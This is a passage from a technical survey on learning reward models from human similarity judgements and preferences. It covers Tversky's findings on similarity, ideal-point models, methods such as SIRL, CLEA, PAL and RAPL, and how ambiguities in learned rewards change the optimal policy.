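The second premise also assumes that people's judgements are based on a distance metric. A metric must be the same in both directions, satisfy the triangle inequality, and put each object at distance zero from itself. Tversky (1977) questioned all three conditions in *Features of Similarity*.

His best-known evidence is that similarity judgments depend on the direction of the comparison. He used 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the same pairs in opposite orders on a 20-point scale. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

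Tversky explained this by treating each object as a set of features. Similarity rises with the features two objects share and falls with the features only one of them has, and people give more weight to the distinctive features of the object they are asked about. Suppose the shared features of China and North Korea count for 5, China's own features for 4 and North Korea's own for 1. If the distinctive features of the country being asked about get a weight of 0.8 and those of the other country get 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.4. The similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

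A single triplet answer can still be meaningful despite an asymmetry like this, because both comparisons start from the same anchor. But the embedding theorems combine answers with different anchors, which relies on distance being symmetric.

*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2025) tests whether people's similarity judgements are compatible with a symmetric distance. Suppose a person says that A is closer to B than to C, B is closer to C than to A, and C is closer to A than to B. No symmetric distance can produce these answers, because they would make the distance between A and B smaller than itself. Someone answering at random would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time. In the experiments, four people compared visual textures and two of them also compared faces, and each person's rankings in each experiment gave 28,000 triplet judgements.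 The results were almost entirely compatible with a symmetric distance.

But Victor and colleagues' main test covers three stimuli at a time, so it can miss cycles in larger sets. Textures and faces also may not differ in prominence as much as China and North Korea do. Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, and psychologists who later tried to extend his work on countries found the asymmetries less robust than they had expected. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the country ratings with language models and found that the order of the countries changed the models' ratings too, though not always significantly.

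Similarity judgements can also conflict with the triangle inequality. Tversky's example is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. In *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, people rated love as highly similar to both missing and forgiving, but rated missing and forgiving as very dissimilar to each other. Rescaling the distances can restore the inequality without changing any triplet answer, but the rescaled distances might not fit in a few dimensions.

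Context can also change the answers. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria.

| Choices | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

People choose Sweden more often than Hungary when the third country is Poland, but much less often when it is Norway. Tversky argued that the third country changes how people group the others, and so which features they notice. Another explanation is that similar countries take choices from each other. If everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, and everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, Sweden's share would be 49% in the first case and 40% in the second, a much smaller change than the one observed. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online record of replications, describes the results of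 Evers and Lakens (2014) as mixed. They found an average context effect of 4.75%, compared with 9% in Tversky's study, but in a further analysis the remaining effect was only 0.41% and not significant.

A triplet question has only two options, so this kind of vote-splitting can't occur, but the wording still matters. Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies. People seem to focus on shared features when judging similarity and on distinctive features when judging difference, so asking which pair is closer may produce a different embedding from asking which pair is farther apart.

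Some apparent failures of a single distance come from combining the judgements of people who see similarity differently. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses judgements of which of two distorted images is closer to a reference image. A model that gives each image one similarity score for everyone fails substantially, but nearly all the violations disappear once the model allows people to differ. Each person's judgements may therefore be consistent with a single distance even if the group's combined judgements aren't.

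Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by telling people what to compare. *AlignFace* (2026) asked 78 people which of two faces was more similar to a reference face overall, and asked 611 people which was more similar in one of 20 named attributes. After exclusions, there were 8,880 judgements of overall similarity and 72,450 of particular attributes. The exclusions covered comparisons where each face received 30% to 70% of the choices, which removes some unclear questions but also many of the near-ties that constrain an embedding most. A developer could similarly name an attribute such as accuracy or politeness. If the attribute is quality, this is the question discussed in the previous section.

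Some models of similarity don't use a metric. *Progress and current challenges with the quantum similarity model* (Pothos, Barque-Duran and colleagues, 2015) reviews one in which similarity depends on a sequence of geometric projections, and context adds earlier steps to the sequence. Such a model may describe people's similarity judgments better, but the Lipschitz argument requires a single distance for each pair.

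### Learning features from similarity and rewards from preferences

A developer can use similarity judgements without treating them as evidence of value. In SIRL, Bobu and colleagues use similarity answers to learn which features of a robot's behaviour matter, then use pairwise preferences to learn the reward. In their motivating example, a person sometimes wants a robot to carry a mug of coffee far from a laptop, and on other days wants the mug kept close to the laptop so that the rest of the table stays clear. These preferences are opposed, but both depend on the mug's distance from the laptop.

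A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Each similarity answer picks the two most alike of three trajectories, and training adjusts the network to put that pair close together and the third farther away. For a pair x and y and an odd one out z, one part of the training loss is

max(d(x, y) − d(x, z) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between the networks' outputs and α is a required margin. The loss adds the same expression with x and y swapped, because neither is the anchor. It is zero once z is farther from both x and y than they are from each other, by at least the margin.

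The person then answers ordinary preference questions. A second network takes φ's output and learns a reward from these answers using the Bradley-Terry model. Ana and Ben could therefore share one representation but have opposite rewards. The developer also doesn't have to choose a Lipschitz constant, because the preferences show how the reward changes with the features.

This still requires the reward to depend only on what φ preserves. Bobu and colleagues keep φ fixed while they train the reward, which worked best for SIRL. With φ fixed, two trajectories with the same φ output get the same reward, however many preferences are collected. In a language version, this would happen if φ gave the same output for the two instructions about alcohol.

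Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a 5-by-5 grid containing a laptop and two obstacles. The features that matter are its distances to these objects and the angle at which it holds a cup. In JacoRobot, a robot arm moves over a table near a laptop and a person, and each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. The four features that matter are its height above the table, whether it stays upright, and its distances to the laptop and the person.

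They compared SIRL with four kinds of representation.

- A variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without any human answers.
- A network trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards.
- A network trained on the preferences of one simulated person who gives every feature equal weight.
- A random network with no training.

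The researchers gave SIRL and the networks trained on preferences the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. They measured how well each representation predicted the four features and how accurately a reward trained on top of it predicted new preferences. The second measure used 20 new rewards, with 10 to 190 preference questions for each.

With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did better than all the alternatives on both measures in both environments. With 100 answers in JacoRobot, it predicted preferences no better than chance unless it started from the VAE. The random network often did better than the networks trained on preferences, which may have learned patterns that fitted their training rewards but not the new ones.

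The simulated person judged similarity using the four features, and every reward was a weighted sum of the same four. The results therefore show that SIRL can recover shared features when they exist, but they don't show that real people's similarity judgements and preferences depend on the same features.

The ten-person user study used JacoRobot with only the table and laptop features. Participants were aged 20 to 28 and mostly had technical backgrounds. The researchers trained one representation on everyone's 1,000 similarity answers. They then gave each participant a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should avoid by staying high above the table. For each participant, they trained a separate reward on 70 of that person's 100 preferences and tested it on the other 30.

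Rewards built on SIRL predicted these preferences better than rewards built on a random network (p = 0.025). The result was almost the same when SIRL used only the other nine people's similarity answers (p = 0.043), so one person's answers can help a robot learn another person's reward. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of comparing trajectories on a screen.

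The study's only baseline was the random network, so we don't know whether another 1,000 preference answers from the participants would have helped more than the similarity questions. The researchers also explained the two features before asking any questions, and they acknowledge that this almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation.

### Finding the features in other ways

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) argue that people may have little motivation to answer similarity questions, since their goal is to customise a robot. Their method, CLEA, builds triplets from what people do while customising it. They asked 25 people to choose videos, sounds and head movements for a small robot that finds lost items. Participants could browse up to a hundred options at a time and try any of them on the robot. CLEA treats two sounds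 that someone tried as more alike than either is to one they ignored, and two ignored sounds as more alike than either is to one they tried.

A person's choice of what to try reflects their interests, but these triplets don't show which options the person tried and which they ignored. If Ben tried exactly the sounds that Ana ignored and ignored the ones she tried, his choices and hers could produce the same triplets. CLEA therefore also needs preferences, which a second group of 42 people supplied by ranking sets of five behaviours.

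Dennler and colleagues compared CLEA with a random network, large pretrained networks, and networks that learn to reconstruct the behaviours. They tested five representation sizes for each of the three types of behaviour. They scored preference learning by how closely the direction of the estimated reward matched the person's favourite behaviour, averaged over 100 comparisons, with 1 being a perfect match. A version of CLEA scored highest in 13 of the 15 tests. With eight numbers per behaviour, the best scores were:

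| Behaviour | Best version of CLEA | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.315 | 0.269 |
| Sounds | 0.438 | 0.267 |
| Head movements | 0.284 | 0.207 |

When a larger network predicted people's choices of head movement, the random representation did as well as CLEA. The comparison also leaves out SIRL's similarity questions, so it doesn't show which kind of triplet works better.

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) uses SIRL's distance to find goals similar to the one a person requested. In tests with simulated people, SIRL ranked the person's preferred alternative first 12 times, compared with 9 times for each of two methods based on pretrained models. But SIRL learned similarity from the simulated person's internal state, which the other methods couldn't access. That similarity depended on what the person intended to do, whereas SIRL was designed to learn a general similarity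 that doesn't depend on preferences.

People can also name the features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person might tell a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then adds distance from the laptop to the robot's list of features, extends it to other electronics, and removes features that no longer matter. In a navigation test, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 out of 1 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening. Although the instruction about the laptop expresses a preference, the new method uses it only to choose the features, and still learns how much each one matters from demonstrations of the task.

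## If reward means closeness to an ideal point

Ana and Ben agree about which dishes are alike but have opposite favourites. The ideal-point model explains how both can be true. Everyone shares one embedding, each person has an ideal point somewhere in it, and the reward falls with distance from that point:

r(x) = g(d(x, u)),

where u is the ideal point and g is a decreasing function, such as g(d) = −d or g(d) = −d².

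The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the model in 1950. Psychologists call his method of recovering an embedding from preferences *unfolding*. If we mark the outcomes on a strip of paper and fold it at a person's ideal point, the outcomes lie in her order of preference, starting from the fold. Recovering the original strip from several people's preference orders means undoing the folds.

*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) describes the ideal point as the combination of features that a person most prefers. It doesn't have to be an existing outcome, so a customer's ideal soup may be one that no restaurant serves.

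### A triplet comparison anchored at the ideal

Suppose soups A and B have saltiness 1 and 7, and a customer's ideal is 2.5. Soup A is 1.5 from her ideal and soup B is 4.5 from it, so she answers A whether we ask which soup is closer to her ideal or which she prefers. Under this model the two questions always have the same answer, since r(x) > r(y) exactly when x is closer than y to the ideal point u. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) therefore describes a preference as a triplet comparison whose anchor, the ideal point, is unknown.

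Triplets with other anchors reveal the shape of the embedding but not the location of u. C is closer to A than to D whether the customer loves salt or hates it. If one of the soups were her ideal and we knew which, we could get her whole ranking from triplets anchored at that soup. But knowing which soup is ideal is already information about value, and we would need a source other than triplets to learn it.

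### What the distances leave open

Even if triplets have fixed the positions of the four soups, the ideal could be anywhere.

| Saltiness of the ideal | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | B, A, C, D |
| 1.5 to 2 | B, C, A, D |
| 2 to 3.5 | C, B, A, D |
| 3.5 to 4 | C, B, D, A |
| 4 to 5 | C, D, B, A |
| above 5 | D, C, B, A |

The ranking changes only when the ideal point crosses the midpoint between two soups. The six pairs have six midpoints, which divide the line into seven intervals, so only 7 of the 24 possible rankings fit the model. None of the seven puts B or C last, so a customer who liked B least would contradict the model.

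A hundred soups on a line can have at most 4,951 rankings. If we know their positions and the customer makes no mistakes, 13 well-chosen preferences are enough to find her ranking. Without the positions, it takes at least 525. Needing fewer preferences is the main benefit of learning the geometry first, but this benefit shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Four soups in a plane can have at most 18 of the 24 rankings, but in three dimensions they can have all 24, so the model doesn't rule any out.

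The function g is also free. Suppose the ideal is 8. With g(d) = −d, the rewards of the four soups are −8, −7, −5 and −1, which are 0, 1, 3 and 7 shifted down by 8. An even gamble between A and D is worth −4.5, so the customer prefers it to C, which is worth −5. With g(d) = −d², the rewards are −64, −49, −25 and −1. The gamble is worth −32.5, so she prefers C.

Both functions rank the soups D, C, B, A, so we can't tell the functions apart using noiseless preferences between soups. Triplets don't help either, because they don't depend on g. We could tell the functions apart using her choices between gambles. We could also use the frequency of her mistakes if we knew the link function. For example, under the logistic rule, the log-odds of preferring C to B are 2 with the first function and 24 with the second.

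### Finding the ideal from preferences

In a plane, each preference shows which side of a straight line the ideal point is on, just as the question about bird and fish did for red.

Xu and Davenport study outcomes with known features, where the squared distance from an outcome x to the ideal point u is (x − u)ᵀM(x − u). The matrix M weights the features and their interactions, as Φ did for triplets. In their example, a shoe buyer prefers one material when the price is $50 and another when it is $200. Euclidean distance can't represent this interaction.

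For a fixed M, Xu and Davenport prove that the ideal point is identifiable if and only if M is positive definite, which means that every difference in features adds some distance. Two candidate ideals u and w are equally far from an outcome x exactly when

(2x − u − w)ᵀ M (u − w) = 0.

If this holds for every x, then M(u − w) must be zero, so u = w if M is positive definite. If M gives no weight to some feature, such as the colour of the bowl, we can move the ideal along that feature without changing any distance. We then can't find the customer's ideal colour, but colour doesn't affect her preferences.

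The proof uses exact distances to every possible outcome. Preferences among a few outcomes are less informative. In the soup example, they only place the ideal in one of seven intervals.

Preferences can also reveal M. If soups differ only in saltiness and thickness, those the customer likes equally lie on an ellipse around her ideal, and the shape of the ellipse shows how she trades one feature against the other. So when outcomes have known features, preferences can reveal both how distance is measured and which outcomes are better. Noiseless preferences don't determine the scale of M, because multiplying M by a positive number changes neither the ranking nor the ideal.

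### Many people who share a metric

Learning M from one person takes many answers. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, spread the work over K people who have different ideals but share the same M. To find the minimum amount of data, they first suppose that each comparison reveals exactly how much the two squared distances differ. For person k and outcomes x and y, this difference is

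xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)ᵀv_k, where v_k = −2Mu_k.

The outcomes' features are known, so each comparison gives a linear equation in M and v_k.

With saltiness as the only feature, M is a single number m. Suppose a customer's answers show that her squared distance to A is 4 more than to B, and that her squared distance to C is 2 less than to B. The two equations are

−m − v = 4 and 8m + 2v = −2,

which give m = 1 and v = −5. Her ideal is −v/(2m) = 2.5. A second customer needs to make only one comparison, because we already know m.

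With d features, M has D = d(d + 1)/2 separate entries and each ideal has d coordinates. Canal and colleagues prove that identifying everything requires

- at least D + dK comparisons in total,
- at least d comparisons from each person, and
- at least D + d + 1 different outcomes.

These conditions aren't always sufficient, but Canal and colleagues give a way to choose comparisons that works with the minimum numbers. For ten features, one person would have to make 65 comparisons, while 55 people sharing the work would need to make only 11 each. In either case, the comparisons must cover at least 66 outcomes.

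The requirements are far from practical for raw language-model representations. With 4,096 features, each person would have to make at least 4,096 comparisons, and the comparisons would have to cover about 8.4 million outcomes.

People's answers contain errors and don't give exact differences in squared distance. Canal and colleagues prove that estimates of M and the v_k from such answers approach the true values as answers accumulate, if there are enough varied outcomes and the link function is known. The link function also fixes the scale of M. If M depends on only r independent combinations of features and many people take part, Canal and colleagues expect a constant multiple of r answers per person to be enough.

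### When each person answers only a few questions

Suppose the first customer had compared only A and B. Her answer gives −m − v = 4, which holds for m = 1 with an ideal of 2.5, m = 2 with an ideal of 1.5, and m = 4 with an ideal of 1. Asking more customers one question each doesn't help, because every customer adds another unknown ideal.

Wang and colleagues prove that in any number of dimensions d, if each person makes d or fewer comparisons, every possible M fits the answers. This holds even with infinitely many people and answers that give the exact differences in squared distance. The theorem applies to almost all finite sets of outcomes.

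The exceptions are sets in which many outcomes lie in lower-dimensional spaces. For example, soups made from one recipe at different strengths lie on a line in feature space. If people compare only soups on that line, two exact comparisons from one person determine distances along it. Combining enough lines, at least 55 for ten features, gives the full M.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who made errors. With ten features and 80 lines, even two comparisons per person gave good estimates when enough people contributed. Small departures from the lines did little harm, but larger ones could make the method fail.

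Triplets also avoid this problem, because their anchors are known outcomes and a new person's answers don't add an unknown ideal. Many people answering one or two triplets each could together determine M up to scale. Each person's preferences would then only have to locate their ideal. According to earlier results that Wang and colleagues cite, that still takes a number of comparisons proportional to d.

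This plan works only if people use the same metric for similarity and for preference, and a test by Canal and colleagues suggests that they may not. The researchers used preferences that 48 people stated between all pairs of 37 colours. They described the colours in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look equally different. A model that kept this perceptual distance and learned only the ideal points predicted preferences much less accurately than a model that also learned M. The learned M gave most of its weight to lightness.

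Triplet questions about how colours look would presumably recover something close to the perceptual distance, which was the wrong one here. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in the test answered triplet questions. The data also cast some doubt on a shared metric, because separate metrics predicted better when each person made many comparisons. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, the shared metric predicted slightly better.

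### PAL

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds personalised reward models on ideal points. It trains them on pairwise choices, each with an identifier for the person who made it, and uses no triplet comparisons.

A neural network places replies in a space that all users share. Each user's ideal is a weighted average of K prototype ideals. The system learns the network and the prototypes from everyone's choices, but each user's K weights only from that user's choices. If saltiness were the only dimension and the prototypes were at 1 and 7, a user with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would have an ideal of 2.5.

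One version of the system, PAL-A, scores a reply by its squared distance from the user's ideal. The other, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so a user can want short answers to factual questions but long stories. PAL-B scores a reply by the inner product of the reply's vector and the ideal's. Because all reply vectors have length 1, this ranks the replies to a prompt exactly as distance from the ideal would.

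With prototypes, each user needs to give fewer answers. A new user adds K − 1 unknowns instead of d, so the impossibility theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't apply. For a linear version of PAL-A with many users, Chen and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a number of answers proportional to K is enough to predict a user's other choices well. But the system can't represent a user whose ideal isn't a weighted average of the prototypes, such as someone who wants a saltiness of 9 when the prototypes are at 1 and 7.

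The first test used summaries of Reddit posts, in a version of the dataset where summary length determined the labels. Most users were labelled as preferring longer summaries, and a minority as preferring shorter ones. The baselines were DPO, which trains a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and P-DPO, a personalised variant.

| Method | Accuracy for users in the training data | Accuracy for new users |
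|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, best version for each column | 91.1% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, large version, K = 2 | 92.8% | 91.6% |

P-DPO treats all new users alike, while PAL-B received ten comparisons from each. The last column therefore shows the value of adapting to a new user, but not that ideal points are the best way to do so.

A second test used real people's choices between generated images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. On test pairs that didn't overlap with the training data, PAL-B reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the earlier PickScore model trained on the same version of the dataset. PAL-B has only 6.3 million trainable parameters on top of an existing network, while PickScore has 986 million. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats the earlier models even when it uses a single prototype, so this gain doesn't depend on personalisation. They suggest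 that strict instructions to annotators made the choices too uniform.

They then added red or blue filters to some of the images and simulated one group of users who preferred red and another who preferred blue. With as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL-B reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model with one reward for everyone. In both tests where personalisation clearly helped, the disagreement between users came from a rule rather than people's own judgements.

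### RAPL

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RAPL, a method that uses human feedback to fine-tune a network that interprets video. RAPL then rewards a robot for how closely its behaviour, as represented by that network, matches a video of behaviour that the person likes.

RAPL builds its training triplets from preference rankings. A person ranks three videos, and RAPL makes the best one the anchor and records that the second-best is closer to it than the worst is. SIRL instead asks people directly which trajectories are alike.

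This conversion is correct if distance means difference in reward, but it can be wrong under the ideal-point model. If a customer's ideal saltiness is 4.5, she ranks C first, D second and B third. RAPL would record that C is closer to D than to B, although C is 4 away from D and only 2 away from B. Training on such triplets moves equally good outcomes on opposite sides of the ideal closer together. That suits a network meant to recognise good behaviour, but the network's distances no longer describe overall similarity.

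RAPL compares two videos using *optimal transport*, which matches the frames of one to the frames of the other so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible. When the robot's video is matched to the preferred video, its reward at each moment is minus the current frame's contribution to that total. The preferred video therefore acts as the ideal point, and the designers chose for themselves how reward decreases with distance from it.

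In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects together into a goal region. A program ranked 150 sets of three videos using a known reward, and the researchers supplied ten expert demonstrations. RAPL's reward led to success about 70% of the time, similar to training on the true reward. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings, but without the demonstrations, led to success at most about 10% of the time. RAPL's success rate was still about 58% with 50 rankings and 45% with 25.

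Tian and colleagues also tried the same optimal-transport reward with five other visual representations, and none did better than the ordinary reward model. Closeness to a good demonstration was therefore not enough without a representation of what the person cared about.

They then tested RAPL on three tasks with a real robot arm. The person wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl, and lift a bag of chips by its edges. For each task, the person gave 20 preference rankings. RAPL used the resulting reward to generate 200 synthetic rankings for fine-tuning the robot's policy. The scores below are the fraction of trials in which the robot behaved as the person wanted.

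| Source of the rankings used for fine-tuning | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Given the same 20 rankings, RAPL clearly did better than the ordinary reward model. Each score comes from only 15 trials, so a difference of 0.1 is one or two trials and means little.

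### When more is always better

For some qualities, such as the accuracy of a reply, most people want as much as possible. An ideal-point model can imitate this by placing the ideal beyond all the existing outcomes. For example, any ideal above 5 ranks the four soups from saltiest to least salty. But we can't tell from noiseless preferences among these soups whether the ideal is 6 or 600, which matters if the kitchen can make soups saltier than D.

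PAL's result on Reddit summaries is a case of this kind, because each simulated user always preferred either longer summaries or shorter ones. PAL's high accuracy shows that the model can represent such preferences, but it isn't evidence that people have an ideal length.

The fitted ideal point can also be in the wrong place. Xu and Davenport applied their method to applications for a PhD programme at Georgia Tech. They took 33 applicants who received fellowships, 33 who were admitted without one and 34 who were rejected, and treated every applicant in a higher group as preferred to every applicant in a lower group, which gave 3,333 comparisons. They expected the ideal applicant to have the maximum score on everything.

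| Feature | Maximum | Fitted ideal |
|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 170 | 158.08 |
| GRE quantitative | 170 | 162.50 |
| GRE writing | 6 | 4.68 |
| Grade average | 4.0 | 4.06 |
| Recommendation letters | 20.09 | 15.28 |

Taken literally, this model can rank an applicant with a quantitative score of 162 above an otherwise identical applicant with a perfect 170. Xu and Davenport explain that the committee also considered things outside the five features, and that many rejected applicants had higher GRE scores than some fellowship recipients. The model can therefore make it look as if the committee disliked high scores when the real cause is a missing feature. A developer could check whether people really dislike high values of a feature by asking them to compare two outcomes that differ only in that feature.

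### More than one ideal

A customer may love hot soup and iced soup but dislike lukewarm soup. On a temperature scale, no single ideal point can rank lukewarm soup last. If we fit one, it may fall between hot and iced, and the model then recommends lukewarm soup. Pooling answers from people with different ideals can cause the same mistake, in addition to the problems that mixed populations cause under Bradley-Terry.

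One remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest of several ideals. In simulation, RAPL similarly compares the robot's behaviour with the closest of the ten demonstrations. PAL instead averages its prototypes into a single ideal for each user and prompt.

A neural network can also bend the space until the hot and iced soups lie close together, and it can fit any preferences this way. If a reward has a maximum, we can put the ideal at zero on a line and place each outcome at a distance from it equal to the maximum minus the outcome's reward. Every such reward is then closeness to an ideal point in some space. So the ideal-point model is testable only if something other than the preferences constrains the geometry, such as measured features or triplet comparisons. PAL learns its space from the preferences, so its accuracy is weak evidence that people judge replies by their distance from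 an ideal.

### When the target is not the goal

A developer may also take the ideal from a goal image or a demonstration, but this can leave out part of what the person wants. Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with a reward based on closeness to an image of the finished task. In one simulated task, a robot had to push objects to a goal region without entering a forbidden zone. The image-based reward was high whenever the robot made progress towards the goal, even if it crossed the forbidden zone, because the image showed only where the objects should end up.

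A demonstration can mislead even when it shows the best available outcome. Suppose the customer whose ideal saltiness is 4.5 orders soup C, the closest on the menu. If the cook assumes that C is her ideal, he infers that she prefers B to D, since B is 2 away from C and D is 4 away. But she prefers D, which is 2.5 away from her ideal, while B is 3.5 away. More triplet comparisons among the soups would only confirm the distances he already knows, but asking her to choose between B and D would reveal the mistake.

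## Which ambiguities change the optimal policy

Suppose a policy can give any of the four replies A, B, C and D, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and training makes it give the reply with the highest learned reward. It gives D if the learned rewards are 5, 7, 11 and 19 (a positive affine change) or 0, 6, 6.5 and 7 (a monotone change), so neither change causes any regret here. If the learned rewards are 0, −1, −3 and −7, the reflection that triplets can't rule out, the policy gives A and the regret is 7, the largest possible.

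This example is an easy test because only the top reply matters. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) points out that the order of the other options matters once the best one is no longer available. With learned rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 7 for A, B, C and D, the policy still gives D. But if the developer later blocks D, the policy gives A, the worst reply, instead of C.

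### When outcomes are uncertain

A policy often chooses an action without controlling its outcome. Suppose one action leads to D with a 30% chance and otherwise to A, and another leads to C for certain. If A, B, C and D have rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 7, the gamble is worth 2.1 on average and C is worth 3, so the policy should choose C. If the rewards are 0, 1, 10 and 100, the gamble is worth 30 on average and C is worth 10, so the policy should gamble. Both sets of rewards give the same six pairwise answers and the same twelve triplet answers. If the first set is the true reward, a policy trained on the second would take the gamble and lose 0.9 of true reward on average.

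If we know that D is better than A, the triplet answers still determine whether some gambles between A and D are better than C. They place C less than halfway from A to D, so any gamble with at least a 50% chance of D is better than C. They don't settle the comparison when the chance of D is smaller, because C could be anywhere in that half. Noiseless pairwise preferences don't settle it for any of these gambles.

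With more replies, the developer could determine whether the 30% gamble is worth taking. Suppose people judge that reply M is halfway between A and D, N is halfway between A and M, and P is halfway between N and M. C ranks above P, so it is more than 37.5% of the way from A to D, and the gamble isn't worth taking. The developer could also ask people whether they would take it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses a similar choice to prove that noiseless preferences may not identify the optimal policy. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives either a win or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, and the safe action is better if it is worth 9, but the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. If distance means difference in reward, a single triplet comparison anchored at the safe outcome would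 distinguish the two cases, because −10 is closer to 0 than 11 is but farther than 9 is.

### When a task takes several steps

In a task with several steps, the optimal policy maximises the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from each step. With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

*Potential-based shaping* changes the rewards for individual steps but not the optimal policy. We choose a number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose a robot can go from a door to a kitchen through either a hall or a garden. Let γ be 1, and let the potentials be 4 for the door, 6 for the hall, 1 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen.

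| Route | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hall | −1, then 10 | 9 | 1, then 4 | 5 |
| Through the garden | −3, then 10 | 7 | −6, then 9 | 3 |

We add the potential of the hall or garden when the robot arrives and subtract it when the robot leaves, so it cancels. Both returns fall by the door's potential of 4, so the hall is still 2 better. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping is the only kind of addition that preserves the optimal policy for every reward and environment.

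If people judge the distance between whole trajectories by the difference in return, and their triplet answers plus one reliable preference determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation, then the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which policy has the highest expected return. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a transformation corresponds to scaling the step rewards by a positive constant and adding potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state.

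Many other changes to the step rewards also keep the optimal policy, including lowering the garden's first reward from −3 to −300. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. A change is harmless if we can assign each state a new value such that the originally optimal actions achieve it exactly and all other actions fall short. In symbols, there must be a function Ψ with

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

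where R′ is the changed reward and the two sides are equal exactly when action a was optimal in state s.

Monotone changes to step rewards don't generally meet this condition, even in deterministic environments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which an agent can finish in one bad step or two milder ones. If the bad step has a reward of −10 and each milder step has a reward of −4, the longer route is better, with a return of −8 against −10. If the milder steps have rewards of −6 instead, every step keeps its rank, but the longer route's return falls to −12 and the shorter route becomes better.

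Two rewards with the same optimal policy can have different optimal policies once the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds or fails with equal probability, and the alternative is worth 0. Rewards of 11 for success and −10 for failure average 0.5, as do rewards of 1 and 0, so the action is optimal under both. Skalse and colleagues call the change from one to the other *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. If the probability of success falls to 40%, the averages become −1.6 and 0.4, and the action is optimal only under the second reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if feedback can't distinguish between such rewards, it can leave the reward for an action essentially unconstrained wherever the probabilities of its results have changed.

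### Scale under a KL penalty

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. But developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy then maximises its expected reward minus λ times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy has a simple formula, which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses in its proofs:

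π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of reply y under the reference policy, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. If the reference policy gives each of our four replies with probability 1/4 and λ is 1, the formula gives these results.

| Learned rewards | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 7 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 97.9% | 6.9 |
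| 0, 2, 6, 14 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 7.0 |
| 0, 6, 6.5, 7 | under 0.1% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 4.7 |
| 0, −1, −3, −7 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.4 |

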